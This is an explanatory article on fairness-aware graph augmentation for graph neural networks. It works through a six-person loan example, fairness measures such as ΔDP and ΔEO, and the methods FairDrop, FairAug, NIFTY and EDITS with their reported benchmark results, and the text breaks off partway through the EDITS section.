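# Hiding sensitive attributes in graph data before training: how fairness-aware graph augmentation works and what it preserves

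## Graphs, sensitive attributes and how unfairness is measured

Fairness-aware graph augmentation is a family of methods for changing network data before or while a machine-learning model trains on it. These methods aim to make a person's social group hard to predict from the data while keeping the information the model needs for its task. They add or remove links between people, and blank out or reweight some of the recorded facts about them. They are used because models that learn from networks can treat people differently by gender, race or region even when nobody supplies that attribute.

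A graph represents a network as nodes, usually people here, and edges, the links between them. The model takes two matrices as input. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per node and one column per recorded fact, such as income or age. In the usual task, node classification, the model trains on the known labels of some nodes, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, and predicts the labels of the others. The sensitive attribute S records each node's group membership, which should not affect predictions. Most work in the field treats S as binary, with groups 0 and 1.

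### One round of neighbour averaging

The standard model for such data is the graph neural network (GNN), which computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. In the simplified notation of Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, layer k of the network computes

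h_u(k) = σ( W_a · h_u(k−1) + W_n · Σ h_v(k−1) ),

where h_u is the vector of node u, the sum runs over its neighbours v, W_a and W_n are weight matrices that training adjusts, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. The architecture that most fairness papers start from, the graph convolutional network (GCN), replaces the plain sum with a weighted average that includes the node itself. Leave out the trained weights and the non-linear function, and one layer is simply an average over a node and its neighbours.

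A small example with six loan applicants shows the effect. Its setting comes from *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024), which uses loan approval and postcodes to explain the problem. Persons 1, 2 and 3 belong to group 0, and persons 4, 5 and 6 to group 1. Everyone knows everyone else in their own group, and persons 3 and 4 also know each other, which makes seven links. The two columns of X give each person's income in thousands and whether they live in district B.

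| Person | Group (S) | Linked to | Income | In district B | Income after averaging | District B after averaging | Repaid (label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2, 3 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 0.33 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 3 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 0.33 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 2, 4 | 60 | 1 | 45 | 0.50 | no |
| 4 | 1 | 3, 5, 6 | 30 | 1 | 45 | 0.75 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | 4, 6 | 60 | 1 | 40 | 0.67 | yes |
| 6 | 1 | 4, 5 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0.67 | no |

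Person 3's new income value, for example, is the average of the person's own income, those of persons 1 and 2, and that of person 4, who is in a different group: (60 + 60 + 30 + 30) / 4 = 45. A second round averages these new values, so person 4's income also reaches persons 1 and 2, who have no link to person 4. After k rounds, each vector contains information from every node up to k links away.

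### Why deleting the sensitive column is not enough

S appears in neither column of X in this example, so the obvious precaution is already in place. It fails for two reasons.

Other features can act as proxies for the sensitive attribute. Group 1 lives mostly in district B and group 0 mostly outside it, so guessing group from district alone gives the right answer for four of the six people. Ling, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Automated Data Augmentations* that even when X and S share no column, A and X may correlate with S, and a model can then infer part of S from them.

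The links make group membership even easier to infer. After one round of averaging, every member of group 0 has a district value of 0.50 or less and every member of group 1 has 0.67 or more. A cut-off at 0.6 therefore identifies the group of all six people, including persons 3 and 6, whose own addresses suggested the wrong group. After a second round, income also separates the groups, with group 0 between 47.5 and 48.3 and group 1 between 41.7 and 42.5, though each group initially contained both high and low earners.

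On income, the distance between the group means falls from 10 to 6.7 in the first round, because the link between persons 3 and 4 mixes the groups a little. The range within each group shrinks much faster, from 30 to 5, so the two groups no longer overlap.

How strongly this works depends on how often people link to members of their own group. Sensitive homophily measures this as the share of a node's links that lead to members of its own group or, for a whole graph, the share of all links that join members of the same group. Persons 1, 2, 5 and 6 have a sensitive homophily of 1, persons 3 and 4 of 2/3, and the graph of 6/7, or 86%. The value depends on both the graph and the attribute. If S separated the odd-numbered people from the even-numbered ones, only two of the same seven links would stay within a group, and the graph's homophily would be 29%. *FairSample* (2024) describes friendship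 graphs from the Slovak social network Pokec as heterophilic when gender is the sensitive attribute, meaning that most links connect members of different groups.

The same network is extremely homophilic by region. In *Say No to the Discrimination*, Dai and Wang (2020) counted 842,961 links within regions and 39,804 between them in a sample called Pokec-z, a homophily of 95%. With groups of these sizes, random linking would give about 54%. In their graph of professional basketball players, split into US and overseas players, 73% of links stay within a group, compared with about 61% expected by chance.

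Dai and Wang then tested whether the links make predictions less fair. They trained an ordinary neural network on the features alone and a GCN on features and links, with five runs of each. On Pokec-z the GCN was more accurate, at 70.2% against 65.3%, but the gap between the two regions' rates of positive predictions rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percentage points. An intermediate model, given the features and a numerical summary of each node's position in the network, had a gap of 6.9 points. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023) reports synthetic experiments in which high sensitive homophily likewise increased the bias of GNNs. The size of the effect on real graphs is less settled. Qian, Mao and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own tuning in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (2024). The gap rose only from 2.8 to 4.8 points on Pokec-z, and it fell from 4.0 to 2.0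 among the basketball players.

Deleting the proxies as well as S did not reliably narrow the gap in tests by Wang and colleagues. A GCN trained without S had a gap of 8.1 points on Pokec-z and 11.6 on Credit, a graph of credit-card holders in which age is the sensitive attribute. After they also removed the candidate related features, the gaps were 8.0 and 12.9. Removal helped noticeably only on the basketball graph, where the gap was still 24.8 points. *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which studies fairness when S is unrecorded, reports similar gaps for plain GCNs, 8.2 on Pokec-z and 11.9 on Credit. Deleting columns does not change A, and the remaining columns can still carry a weak trace of S that averaging makes clearer.

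### Two measures of unfairness

The gap in these comparisons is the demographic parity gap, ΔDP, which some papers write ΔSP, for statistical parity. With Ŷ for the prediction,

ΔDP = | P(Ŷ = 1 given S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 given S = 1) |.

Researchers compute it on test nodes and usually state it in percentage points. The equal opportunity gap, ΔEO, is the same difference counted only among nodes whose true label Y is positive:

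ΔEO = | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, S = 1) |.

Suppose a lender approves every applicant with an income value of at least 42. On the original incomes, that rule approves persons 1, 3 and 5. That is two-thirds of group 0 and one-third of group 1, so ΔDP is 33 points. Persons 1 and 2 in group 0 and persons 4 and 5 in group 1 repay. The rule approves one of the two who repay in each group, so ΔEO is 0. Three of its six decisions are correct.

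With the averaged incomes, the same cut-off approves persons 1, 2, 3 and 4, who make up all of group 0 and one-third of group 1, so ΔDP doubles to 67 points. Both reliable borrowers in group 0 get a loan, but only one of the two in group 1 does, so ΔEO is 50 points. Accuracy rises from three correct decisions to four. Dai and Wang found the same pattern on Pokec-z, and it explains why practitioners are reluctant to discard the links.

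The two measures can give different results because ΔDP doesn't use the true labels. In the example, both groups repay at the same rate, two-thirds. If person 4 had defaulted, group 1's rate would have been one-third, and the base-rate gap, the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels, would have been 33 points. A perfect predictor would then have a ΔDP of 33 and a ΔEO of 0. Reducing ΔDP to zero would require wrong predictions, and whether that is fair depends on why the base rates differ, which neither measure takes into account.

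A further subtlety concerns scores and decisions. Most models first produce a score between 0 and 1 and then apply a cut-off. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, proved an upper limit on the difference between the two groups' average scores. With a standard softmax output it is

(L/√2) · ( ‖W‖ · δ + 2 · max_k √tr(W C_k Wᵀ) ),

where δ limits the distance between the group means of the final node vectors, C_k is the covariance (the spread) of those vectors within group k, W holds the weights of the last layer and L = 1/2. The spread enters because a non-linear output can turn equal means into unequal average scores. But the limit applies to scores, and people receive decisions. In the loan example one round of averaging shrinks both the distance between the means and the spread within the groups, so for fixed weights the limit falls, while the gap in approvals doubles. A guarantee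 about average scores therefore does not carry over automatically to the decisions behind the usual ΔDP figures.

Both gaps can also be zero when a lender ignores every difference between applicants. A lender who approves all six applicants approves 100% of each group and 100% of the reliable borrowers in each group, so ΔDP and ΔEO are both zero. Four of the six decisions are correct, as many as with the rule based on averaged incomes. Both gaps are also zero if the lender refuses everyone.

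Such models occur in practice. Qian and colleagues ran FairGNN, Dai and Wang's fairness method, on the basketball graph and tried several rules for choosing which stage of training to keep. One common rule keeps the stage with the highest AUC on validation data, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The model chosen this way had an AUC of 79.8, the highest of any rule they tried, and both gaps were 0.00. Its accuracy was 47.9% and its F1 score was 0.00. F1 combines precision and recall and is zero only when a model makes no correct positive predictions, so these figures are consistent with a model that placed every player in the lower salary class. F1 would not have revealed the opposite failure, since approving all six loan applicants gives an F1 of 0.80, higher than the averaging rule's 0.75. The share of positive predictions would reveal both failures.

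Ling and colleagues point out that a graph that links everyone to everyone and sets every feature to zero contains no bias, since all its nodes are equivalent. Like a constant prediction, such a graph is unbiased but useless, so any method that hides S by changing the graph needs something to stop it from producing one.

### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

Dai and Wang sort fairness methods by when they intervene. Pre-processing changes the data before training, by correcting labels, revising features or, in a graph, editing links. In-processing changes the training objective or the model, for example by adding a penalty that grows as predictions become easier to link to S. Post-processing changes only the predicted labels. In the example, the lender could approve everyone by lowering the cut-off to 40 for group 1 only, but it would need to know each applicant's group when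 making the decision.

Changing the data is appealing because the result can be reused. If an organisation can produce one cleaned graph, in principle anyone can train any model on it, for any task, without knowing S or adding a fairness term to their code. In-processing must be repeated for each new model. Kariotakis and Konar add that its fairness term needs extensive tuning and that adversarial versions, which train two networks against each other, can be unstable.

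They also criticise pre-processing. Choosing which links to edit is a combinatorial problem. Six people allow 15 possible links and therefore 32,768 different graphs, while Pokec-z allows about 2.3 billion possible links. Their more serious objection is that the same link can carry information about both the task and S. The friendship between persons 1 and 2 helps the lender recognise person 2 as a reliable borrower, but it also helps mark person 2 as a member of group 0. Somebody who cleans the graph without a particular task in mind cannot directly control how much information about the task is lost along with the information about S.

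The boundary between the categories is blurred in practice, and papers classify the same method differently. FairVGNN masks features correlated with S and trains an adversary alongside. Zhu and colleagues count it as in-processing, while Luo, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *FairGU*, list it as pre-processing. Both choices are defensible, since FairVGNN alters the input but does so during training. Kariotakis and Konar place FairDrop, which removes links at random but is more likely to remove those within a group, in two families within a single paper, first among the pre-processing methods and later among those that alter how information travels along edges. Knowing whether a method leaves behind a fixed graph that others can use is more informative than knowing its label.

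### The usual test graphs

Most of the published evidence comes from six graphs. Dai and Wang assembled the two Pokec samples and the NBA graph, and Agarwal and colleagues introduced the other three. The sizes below are from Qian and colleagues.

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Sensitive attribute | Label | Where the links come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 403 | 10,621 | US or overseas player | salary above or below the median | relationships on Twitter |
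| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 617,958 | region | working field | friendships on Pokec |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 517,047 | region | working field | friendships on Pokec |
| German | 1,000 | 21,742 | gender | good or bad credit risk | similar credit accounts |
| Credit | 30,000 | 1,421,858 | age (under or over 25) | default on payment | similar spending and payment |
| Bail, also called Recidivism | 18,876 | 311,870 | race | bail or no bail | similar criminal records and demographics |

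The letters in the Pokec names refer to provinces. According to *FairSample*, Pokec-z samples users from Žilina and Pokec-n samples users from Nitra. The sensitive attribute is which of two major regions within the province a user lives in. This makes Pokec a convenient test of the methods, though discrimination by region is relatively mild.

The last column of the table matters most for methods that edit links. In NBA and Pokec, a link records something that people did. German, Credit and Bail began as ordinary tables of individuals with no network, and the datasets' makers linked individuals with similar records. Those links therefore largely repeat the features, a weakness that Qian and colleagues criticise. Some tests also use artificial graphs with adjustable bias, including the test of EDITS, a method for making the two groups' data look alike.

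Papers that name the same dataset do not always use the same data. They often use the names Pokec-z and Pokec-n both for the full samples, which have about 67,000 nodes each, and for filtered versions with fewer than 8,000. Even for the full version of Pokec-z, Dai and Wang count 882,765 links, while Qian and colleagues count 617,958. The number of features is 59 in Dai and Wang, 69 in Qian and colleagues, and 277 in Wang and colleagues. Dai and Wang used 500 training labels, while Wang and colleagues trained on half of all nodes.

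The results vary accordingly. For a plain GCN on Pokec-n, with no fairness method, Dai and Wang measured a ΔDP of 9.6 points, Qian and colleagues 7.8, Zhu and colleagues 2.8, and Wang and colleagues 1.4. A fairness method with a gap of 2 points on this graph may therefore have removed most of the bias or none of it, and the only way to tell is to compare it with the plain GCN from the same experiment.

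## FairDrop and FairAug: editing the graph by fixed rules

Averaging over neighbours exposes group membership because most links join people of the same group. The most direct remedy is to remove some of those links. *FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) does this with one random rule and one adjustable number.

### How FairDrop chooses links

FairDrop first builds a mask, a matrix of the same size as A, in which an entry is 1 if the two people belong to different groups and 0 if they belong to the same group. Each entry then randomly keeps its value with probability ½ + δ or flips with probability ½ − δ, where the user sets δ between 0 and ½. Finally, FairDrop multiplies A by the altered mask, entry by entry, so a link is kept only where the mask entry is 1. The random step comes from randomised response, a survey technique in which a coin toss decides whether a respondent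 answers a sensitive question honestly.

The result is a pair of survival probabilities:

P(a between-group link survives) = ½ + δ

P(a within-group link survives) = ½ − δ

At δ = 0, FairDrop is ordinary edge dropout, which removes half of all links regardless of group and is used by practitioners to reduce overfitting. At δ = ½, it removes every within-group link and keeps every between-group link. FairDrop draws a new random copy of the graph for each epoch (one pass of training), so it doesn't produce a single cleaned graph that others can reuse.

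The table uses the link counts that Dai and Wang give for Pokec-z to show how the rule changes a strongly segregated network. Its numbers are expected values.

| δ | Within-group links left | Between-group links left | Share of all links left | Within-group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no FairDrop | 842,961 | 39,804 | 100% | 95.5% |
| 0 | 421,481 | 19,902 | 50% | 95.5% |
| 0.25 | 210,740 | 29,853 | 27% | 88% |
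| 0.45 | 42,148 | 37,814 | 9% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 39,804 | 4.5% | 0% |

Spinelli and colleagues used δ = 0.25 throughout their main tests. On Pokec-z, that setting deletes almost three-quarters of the links but still leaves seven within-group links for every between-group one, down from 21. Reducing the within-group share to roughly the 54% that random linking would give requires a δ of about 0.45, which leaves only one link in eleven.

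The effect of a given δ depends on the graph. On the basketball graph, which has 12,169 within-group and 4,401 between-group links, the same setting of δ = 0.25 lowers the within-group share from 73% to 48%, well below the 61% expected from random linking.

Among the six loan applicants, δ = ½ would leave only the link between persons 3 and 4. One round of averaging then gives both of them an income value of 45 and doesn't change anyone else's. Persons 1, 3, 4 and 5 now meet the lender's cut-off of 42. They make up two-thirds of each group, so ΔDP falls from 67 points to zero. Four of the six decisions are correct, as before. But ΔEO stays at 50 points and changes direction, because both reliable borrowers in group 1 get a loan and only one of the two in group 0 does. Person 2, who had qualified because of friends' incomes, now has no links and doesn't get a loan.

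### What FairDrop achieved in its own tests

Spinelli and colleagues tested link prediction, in which a model estimates whether two nodes have a link. For this task, ΔDP compares pairs of nodes instead of individual nodes, measuring the difference between the rates of predicted links for same-group and different-group pairs. They used three citation networks, with each article's subject category as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute.

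On one of them, Cora, a plain GCN had a gap of 53.5 points. Random edge dropout raised it to 56.4 and FairDrop lowered it to 52.9. Accuracy was 82.4% with either kind of dropout and 81.0% without dropout. FairDrop's 0.6-point improvement over the untouched graph was much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 2.5 points. FairDrop had a clearer effect with a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It reduced the gap from 54.9 to 48.9 points on Cora and from 42.3 to 37.4 on PubMed.

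FairAdj, which learns a new adjacency matrix during training, went much further on Cora, to 32.3 points, but its accuracy fell to 71.8%. It also took 41 seconds to train, compared with 2 seconds for FairDrop.

A separate experiment measured how well a classifier could recover the sensitive attribute from node vectors produced by Node2Vec, which uses random walks along the links. On a network of co-authors from five continents, a neural network recovered an author's continent with a balanced accuracy of 34% after FairDrop, compared with 64% for DeBayes and 74% for FairWalk, two other fairness methods. But when the classifier received the vectors of both authors on a link, its score after FairDrop was 72%.

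The gap was larger on a Facebook graph with gender as the sensitive attribute. The classifier scored 50%, no better than chance, on a single person's vector, but 99% on the vectors of two friends together. Each person appears in many links, so the higher score may partly reflect the same people appearing in the training data. Even so, testing one vector at a time can miss information that someone with more of the data could still get.

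Raising δ helps only up to a point. On the citation network Citeseer, values between 0.2 and 0.3 reduced the gap without hurting prediction quality, but quality dropped sharply at higher values. Spinelli and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of the graphs and to the loss of randomness once the rule removes nearly the same links every time.

### The theorem behind FairAug

In *Fair Node Representation Learning via Adaptive Data Augmentation*, Kose and Shen (2022) object that FairDrop's parameter ignores the graph's structure. Their method, FairAug, sets its probabilities using counts from the graph. They derive its rules from an analysis of how averaging passes on group differences.

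Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the two groups' mean feature values before averaging. Let b₀ be the average share of neighbours from the other group among members of group 0, and b₁ the same for group 1, counting each person as their own neighbour. If everyone sat exactly at their group's mean, a member of group 1 with a share b of neighbours in group 0 would move to μ₁ + b(μ₀ − μ₁). Taking the mean over each group gives

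distance between group means after averaging = (1 − b₀ − b₁)(μ₀ − μ₁), give or take 2Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between any person and their group's mean. With no between-group links the distance stays as it was. If half of everyone's neighbours come from the other group, it vanishes apart from the error term.

The theorem turns this into an upper limit on the correlation between S and the averaged features. Write ρ for the list of correlations, one per feature, and ‖·‖₁ for the sum of absolute values. Then

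‖ρ‖₁ ≤ ‖c‖₁ · ( ‖μ₀ − μ₁‖₁ · max(γ₁, γ₂) + 2NΔ ),

with N the number of nodes and

γ₁ = |1 − q₀ − q₁|, γ₂ = |1 − 2·min(b₀, b₁)|.

Here q₀ and q₁ are the shares of each group with at least one between-group link. For each feature, c equals √(N₀N₁) / (Nσ), where N₀ and N₁ are the group sizes and σ is the feature's standard deviation after averaging. The income column of the loan example gives these values:

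| Term | Value for income | FairAug rule that aims to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between group means | 10 | feature masking |
| γ₁ | 0.33 | node sampling |
| γ₂ | 0.83 | edge deletion, edge addition |
| Δ | 20 | none |
| c | 0.12 | none |

In the example, averaging brings the groups' mean incomes closer together, but σ falls by a larger proportion, from 15 to about 4, so the correlation between income and group rises from 0.33 to 0.82. None of FairAug's rules targets this fall in σ.

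The theorem guarantees nothing here, because its upper limit is 0.12 × (8.3 + 240), or about 30, and no correlation can exceed 1. The proof counts the error term once per person when once per feature would be enough, but correcting this still leaves a limit of about 6. The term 2NΔ also grows with the number of people in the graph. Kose and Shen present the theorem as a guideline for designing rules, and it is useful only for that. They also acknowledge that γ₁ appears only in the upper limit, not in the exact expression, so lowering γ₁ may not lower the correlation.

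### FairAug's four rules

Feature masking sets whole columns of X to zero, choosing columns at random but favouring those in which the groups differ most. The probability of masking feature i is

min( α · g_i / mean(g), 1 ),

where g_i is the difference between the group means, rescaled so that the smallest difference among the features becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The user sets α, which is roughly the share of features to mask. Kose and Shen prove that, for the same expected number of masked features, this leaves an expected distance between the groups no larger than uniform random masking would.

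The rule's results depend on the units in which features are measured. In the loan example, income and district each have a correlation of 0.33 with group. But the group means differ by 10 for income, measured in thousands, and by 0.33 for district, so the rule would sometimes mask income and never mask district. Putting the features on a common scale first avoids this.

Node sampling keeps everyone who has a between-group link and, within each group, samples an equal number of people who have none. This makes γ₁ zero. In the small version of Pokec-z that Kose and Shen used, only 1,204 of the 7,659 people had a friend in the other region, so the rule would keep about 2,400 people and leave out the rest for that epoch. To avoid losing too many people, they set a minimum number to sample, and γ₁ then fell from 0.66 to 0.11.

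Edge deletion aims at equal numbers of within-group and between-group links. At its standard setting it keeps every between-group link and gives each link inside group k a survival probability of

(number of between-group links) / (2 × number of links inside group k).

Kose and Shen's Pokec-z sample has 1,730 between-group and 39,370 within-group links, so the formula would leave about 3,460 of 41,100 links, or 8%. They judged that this would damage the graph and capped the deletion probability at one half. With the cap, the within-group share falls only from 96% to 92%, and γ₂ from 0.90 to 0.87. The rule was meant to adapt to the graph, but on networks like this one, which motivated the rule, the cap fixes the cut at 50% of within-group links.

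Edge addition reaches the same balance by creating new links. It picks random pairs, one person from each group, among those who already have a between-group link, and connects them until there are as many links between groups as within them. Applied alone to the Pokec-z sample, it would create 37,640 friendships that don't exist, about 60 for each of the 1,204 eligible people. The full FairAug procedure runs node sampling, edge deletion and edge addition in that order, together with feature masking, so edge addition has fewer links left to add.

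### FairAug's experiments

Kose and Shen built FairAug on GRACE, which was introduced in *Deep Graph Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020). GRACE learns node vectors without labels by making two randomly altered copies of the graph and training an encoder to give the same node similar vectors in both copies and different nodes dissimilar ones. FairAug replaces the random changes with its own rules. A simple classifier then predicts the label from the learned vectors. The table shows averages over three random splits of the data, with accuracy in per cent and the gaps in points.

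| Method | Pokec-z accuracy | Pokec-z ΔDP | Pokec-z ΔEO | Pokec-n accuracy | Pokec-n ΔDP | Pokec-n ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 67.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 67.9 | 8.9 | 10.1 |
| FairAug | 67.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 67.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| FairAug without edge deletion | 67.4 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 67.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| FairAug without node sampling | 67.0 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 66.3 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

FairAug nearly halved ΔDP without reducing accuracy. The estimates are rough because they come from only three splits, and the figure of 2.7 on Pokec-z has a standard deviation of 3.2. Still, almost all of the improvement on Pokec-z disappears without node sampling, while ΔDP is, if anything, lower without edge deletion. Kose and Shen explain that node sampling already removes many within-group links, so deleting more distorts the graph and makes the results unstable.

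The benefit of node sampling did not extend to link prediction on two Facebook networks, UCSD34 and Berkeley13, with gender as the sensitive attribute. On UCSD34, ΔDP was 0.49 points with GRACE, 0.71 with FairAug and 0.41 with FairAug without node sampling. On Berkeley13, the three figures were 0.76, 0.70 and 0.68. These differences are all smaller than the variation between runs, and ΔDP was already tiny with GRACE.

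Node sampling can backfire on these networks because of their structure. On UCSD34, about 95% of people have a link to someone of the other gender, so the rule that balances people with and without such links discards many who have them. As a result, γ₂ rose from 0.18 to 0.45. In an eight-node graph that Kose and Shen drew to imitate this structure, applying the rule once increased the distance between the groups' averaged features from 0.56 to 0.89.

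Edge deletion worked better in a GCN trained directly for link prediction on the citation networks. Compared with randomly deleting the same number of links, it lowered ΔDP from 57.2 to 48.8 points on Cora, from 43.1 to 39.9 on Citeseer and from 45.6 to 40.9 on PubMed. Accuracy fell by 2.4, 1.0 and 1.2 points, respectively.

### NIFTY: flipping the attribute

NIFTY, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, edits the sensitive attribute itself. It copies the graph with each node's recorded S flipped from 0 to 1 or the reverse, and trains the encoder to give the node the same vector in both versions. It also trains the encoder to match vectors across copies with small random changes to features and links, and it rescales the network's weights so that small changes in the input cannot produce large changes in the output. On the German credit graph, the share of a GCN's predictions that changed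 when S was flipped fell from 21.4% to 1.1%, and ΔDP fell from 41.9 to 15.1 points. On the bail graph, however, with an architecture called GraphSAGE, the share of changed predictions fell from 6.4% to 0.5% while ΔDP rose from 1.8 to 6.4 points. Flipping S leaves its proxies unchanged, so a model can still rely on them. The lender in the loan example never had S, so flipping it would change none of the lender's decisions, however unequal they are.

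### The case against fixed rules, and for them

Ling and colleagues argue that each of these methods assumes in advance what a fair graph looks like. FairDrop assumes it has fewer links within groups, FairAug assumes it has as many links within groups as between them, and NIFTY assumes that flipping S should change nothing. The right properties may differ between datasets. Ling and colleagues add that forcing a balance can destroy a social network's structure, and that both FairDrop and FairAug may delete most of its links.

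The Pokec-z counts support this. Deleting links until the within-group and between-group numbers were equal would leave 8 or 9% of the network. An equal split isn't neutral either, because random linking would make 54% of links within-group. The choice of which edges to delete also depends on how fairness is defined. An earlier paper, *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning* (2021), offers three separate edge-deletion schemes, based on dyadic fairness (which concerns pairs of people), parity and counterfactual fairness.

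Like other pre-processing, the edge rules also don't depend on the task. Spinelli and colleagues concede that some links matter more than others and suggest choosing links more selectively in future work.

Ling and colleagues also compared the methods under the same protocol. For NIFTY, they used only the part that needs no labels. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent, followed by ΔDP in percentage points.

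| Method | NBA | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 70.1 / 7.5 | 68.3 / 6.4 | 67.8 / 10.8 |
| FairDrop | 69.0 / 3.7 | 67.8 / 5.8 | 67.3 / 4.1 |
| NIFTY | 69.9 / 3.3 | 67.2 / 4.4 | 65.5 / 6.5 |
| FairAug | 66.4 / 5.0 | 69.2 / 5.3 | 68.6 / 5.1 |

No rule had the smallest gap on all three graphs, which supports the objection that a user must try several. The test comes from the paper proposing Graphair, a rival method that learns its edits from the data. Yet every fixed rule had a smaller gap than GRACE on every graph, and accuracy usually fell by no more than a point or two. Such consistent results would be unlikely if the rules' assumptions were poor.

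It remains partly open whether reducing homophily is the right approach. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) notes that structural methods such as FairDrop all reweight links according to the groups they connect, although few researchers have formally studied how a network's structure affects the fairness of predictions. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (2026) gives some support for targeting homophily, though only from a simulated network with three groups. It compared several link-prediction methods, including FairDrop, and found that higher homophily consistently went with a larger ΔDP. It also found that repeatedly retraining a GCN without any fairness measure made the simulated network more homophilic over time.

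The strongest argument for fixed rules is practical. Node2Vec with FairDrop took 50 seconds to train on the co-author network, compared with an average of 33 minutes for DeBayes. FairAug needs to count each kind of node and link only once, before training. Neither method needs an adversary, which can make training unstable. With fixed rules, unlike with a trained editing network, anyone who has the group labels and a list of links can also calculate beforehand how much of the graph will remain and decide whether the loss is acceptable. But this calculation requires S for every node, which many organisations don't have.

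*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) refines the rules with a method called SF-GNN. It looks for within-group links that are especially likely to spread group information because they form triangles or involve hubs, people with very many links. SF-GNN removes some of these links at random, gives others less weight in the averaging, and adds a fairness penalty in training. The paper reports smaller demographic parity gaps on five datasets with competitive accuracy. Reducing a link's weight also partly answers the objection about lost structure, since the link stays in the graph and can still carry some information about the task.

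## EDITS: making the two groups' data look alike

FairDrop and FairAug choose which links to change by counting the links within and between groups. *EDITS* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the two groups' feature values before and after averaging over neighbours. If both groups have the same distribution of values at both stages, it should be harder for a model to treat them differently. EDITS defines two measures of bias based on this idea and edits features and links together to reduce them. The edited graph is then fixed, and anyone can train any GNN on it.

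### Two synthetic networks

Dong and colleagues first showed that features and links can each introduce bias on their own. They generated two networks of 500 men and 500 women, gave each person two numerical features, and compared the features before and after a GCN's averaging step.

In the first network, only the features were biased, not the links. Each feature followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.5 for men and −1.5 for women. Any two people had a 0.2% chance of a link, whatever their gender. Averaging brought the two distributions closer together. A person has about two links, and the neighbours are as likely to be men as women, so their values tend to cancel out. With plain averaging, the distance between the group means should fall from 3 to about 1.3, while the spread within each group stays close to 1. Random links mix the groups much more thoroughly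 than the single between-group link in the loan example.

In the second network, the features were unbiased but the links were biased. Both features followed a normal distribution centred on 0 for everyone. Dong and colleagues ranked all 1,000 people by the sum of their two features. The highest-ranking men formed one community, the lowest-ranking women a second, and everyone else a third. Two people in the same community had a 5% chance of being linked if they were in either of the first two communities, and a 1% chance if they were in the third. Links between the third community and the others were very rare. The men's and women's features started with the same distribution but had different distributions after averaging.

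An example with four people shows why. Suppose two men have the values 2 and −2, and so do two women. The only link is between the man with −2 and the woman with 2. Averaging gives both of them 0 and leaves the other man at 2 and the other woman at −2. The men's mean rises from 0 to 1, and the women's falls from 0 to −1. Because the only link joins a man and a woman, sensitive homophily is zero, and FairDrop at its strongest setting would keep that link. Counting links within groups cannot reveal this kind of bias, because the bias depends on which values the links mix.

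### Measuring the distance between two groups

Dong and colleagues compare distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one group's values would have to move to match the other group's distribution. For a single feature and two groups of equal size, this is the average difference between the groups' values after both lists are sorted and paired in order. In the loan example, the incomes are 30, 60 and 60 in group 0 and 30, 30 and 60 in group 1. The differences are 0, 30 and 0, so the distance is 10.

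Here the result equals the difference between the group means, but the Wasserstein distance also reflects differences in spread. Incomes of 40 and 60 have the same mean as incomes of 50 and 50, yet the distance between the two lists is 10.

Attribute bias is the average distance over all M features:

b_attr = (1/M) · Σ W(X_m⁰, X_m¹),

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the sum runs over the features m, and X_m⁰ and X_m¹ are the normalised values of feature m in groups 0 and 1.

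Structural bias applies the same formula to values that have already travelled along the links. The calculation starts with the matrix

P = α · A_norm + (1 − α) · I.

A_norm is the adjacency matrix with each entry divided by the square root of the product of the two people's numbers of links. The identity matrix I preserves part of each person's own value, and α, which Dong and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how much comes from neighbours. They then combine up to H rounds in a propagation matrix,

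M_H = β₁P + β₂P² + … + β_H P^H.

The power Pʰ covers paths of h steps. Persons 1 and 4 in the loan example have no link, so their entry in P is zero, but both are linked to person 3, so their entry in P² is 0.204 × 0.167, or 0.034. The weights β normally shrink as h grows, which gives nearby people more influence. Multiplying M_H by the normalised feature matrix gives each person's propagated values. The average Wasserstein distance between the two groups' values is b_stru.

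Dong and colleagues also prove that this multiplication is a low-pass filter, which preserves patterns that vary little between linked people and suppresses those that vary a lot. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ, which is low if linked people have similar values. One round preserves a share of 1 − λ/λ_max of the pattern, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's normalised Laplacian matrix and is at most 2. If λ_max is 2, two rounds preserve 81% of a pattern with λ = 0.2 but only 1% of one with λ = 1.8. Group differences vary little between linked people in a segregated network, so the filter preserves them.

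The measure can be misleading when the spread within each group changes. Two groups with a small distance between them can still be distinguished if the values within each group lie even closer together, as the incomes in the loan example do after averaging.

### How EDITS edits features and links

For each feature, EDITS records a person's value before averaging and after each of H rounds, which gives a list of H + 1 numbers. It compares the two groups' full lists one feature at a time and tries to minimise the Wasserstein distance between them, averaged over the features.

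Finding the cheapest way to move the values at every step of training is impractical, so EDITS uses an equivalent formula:

W = the largest possible value of (mean of f in group 0 − mean of f in group 1),

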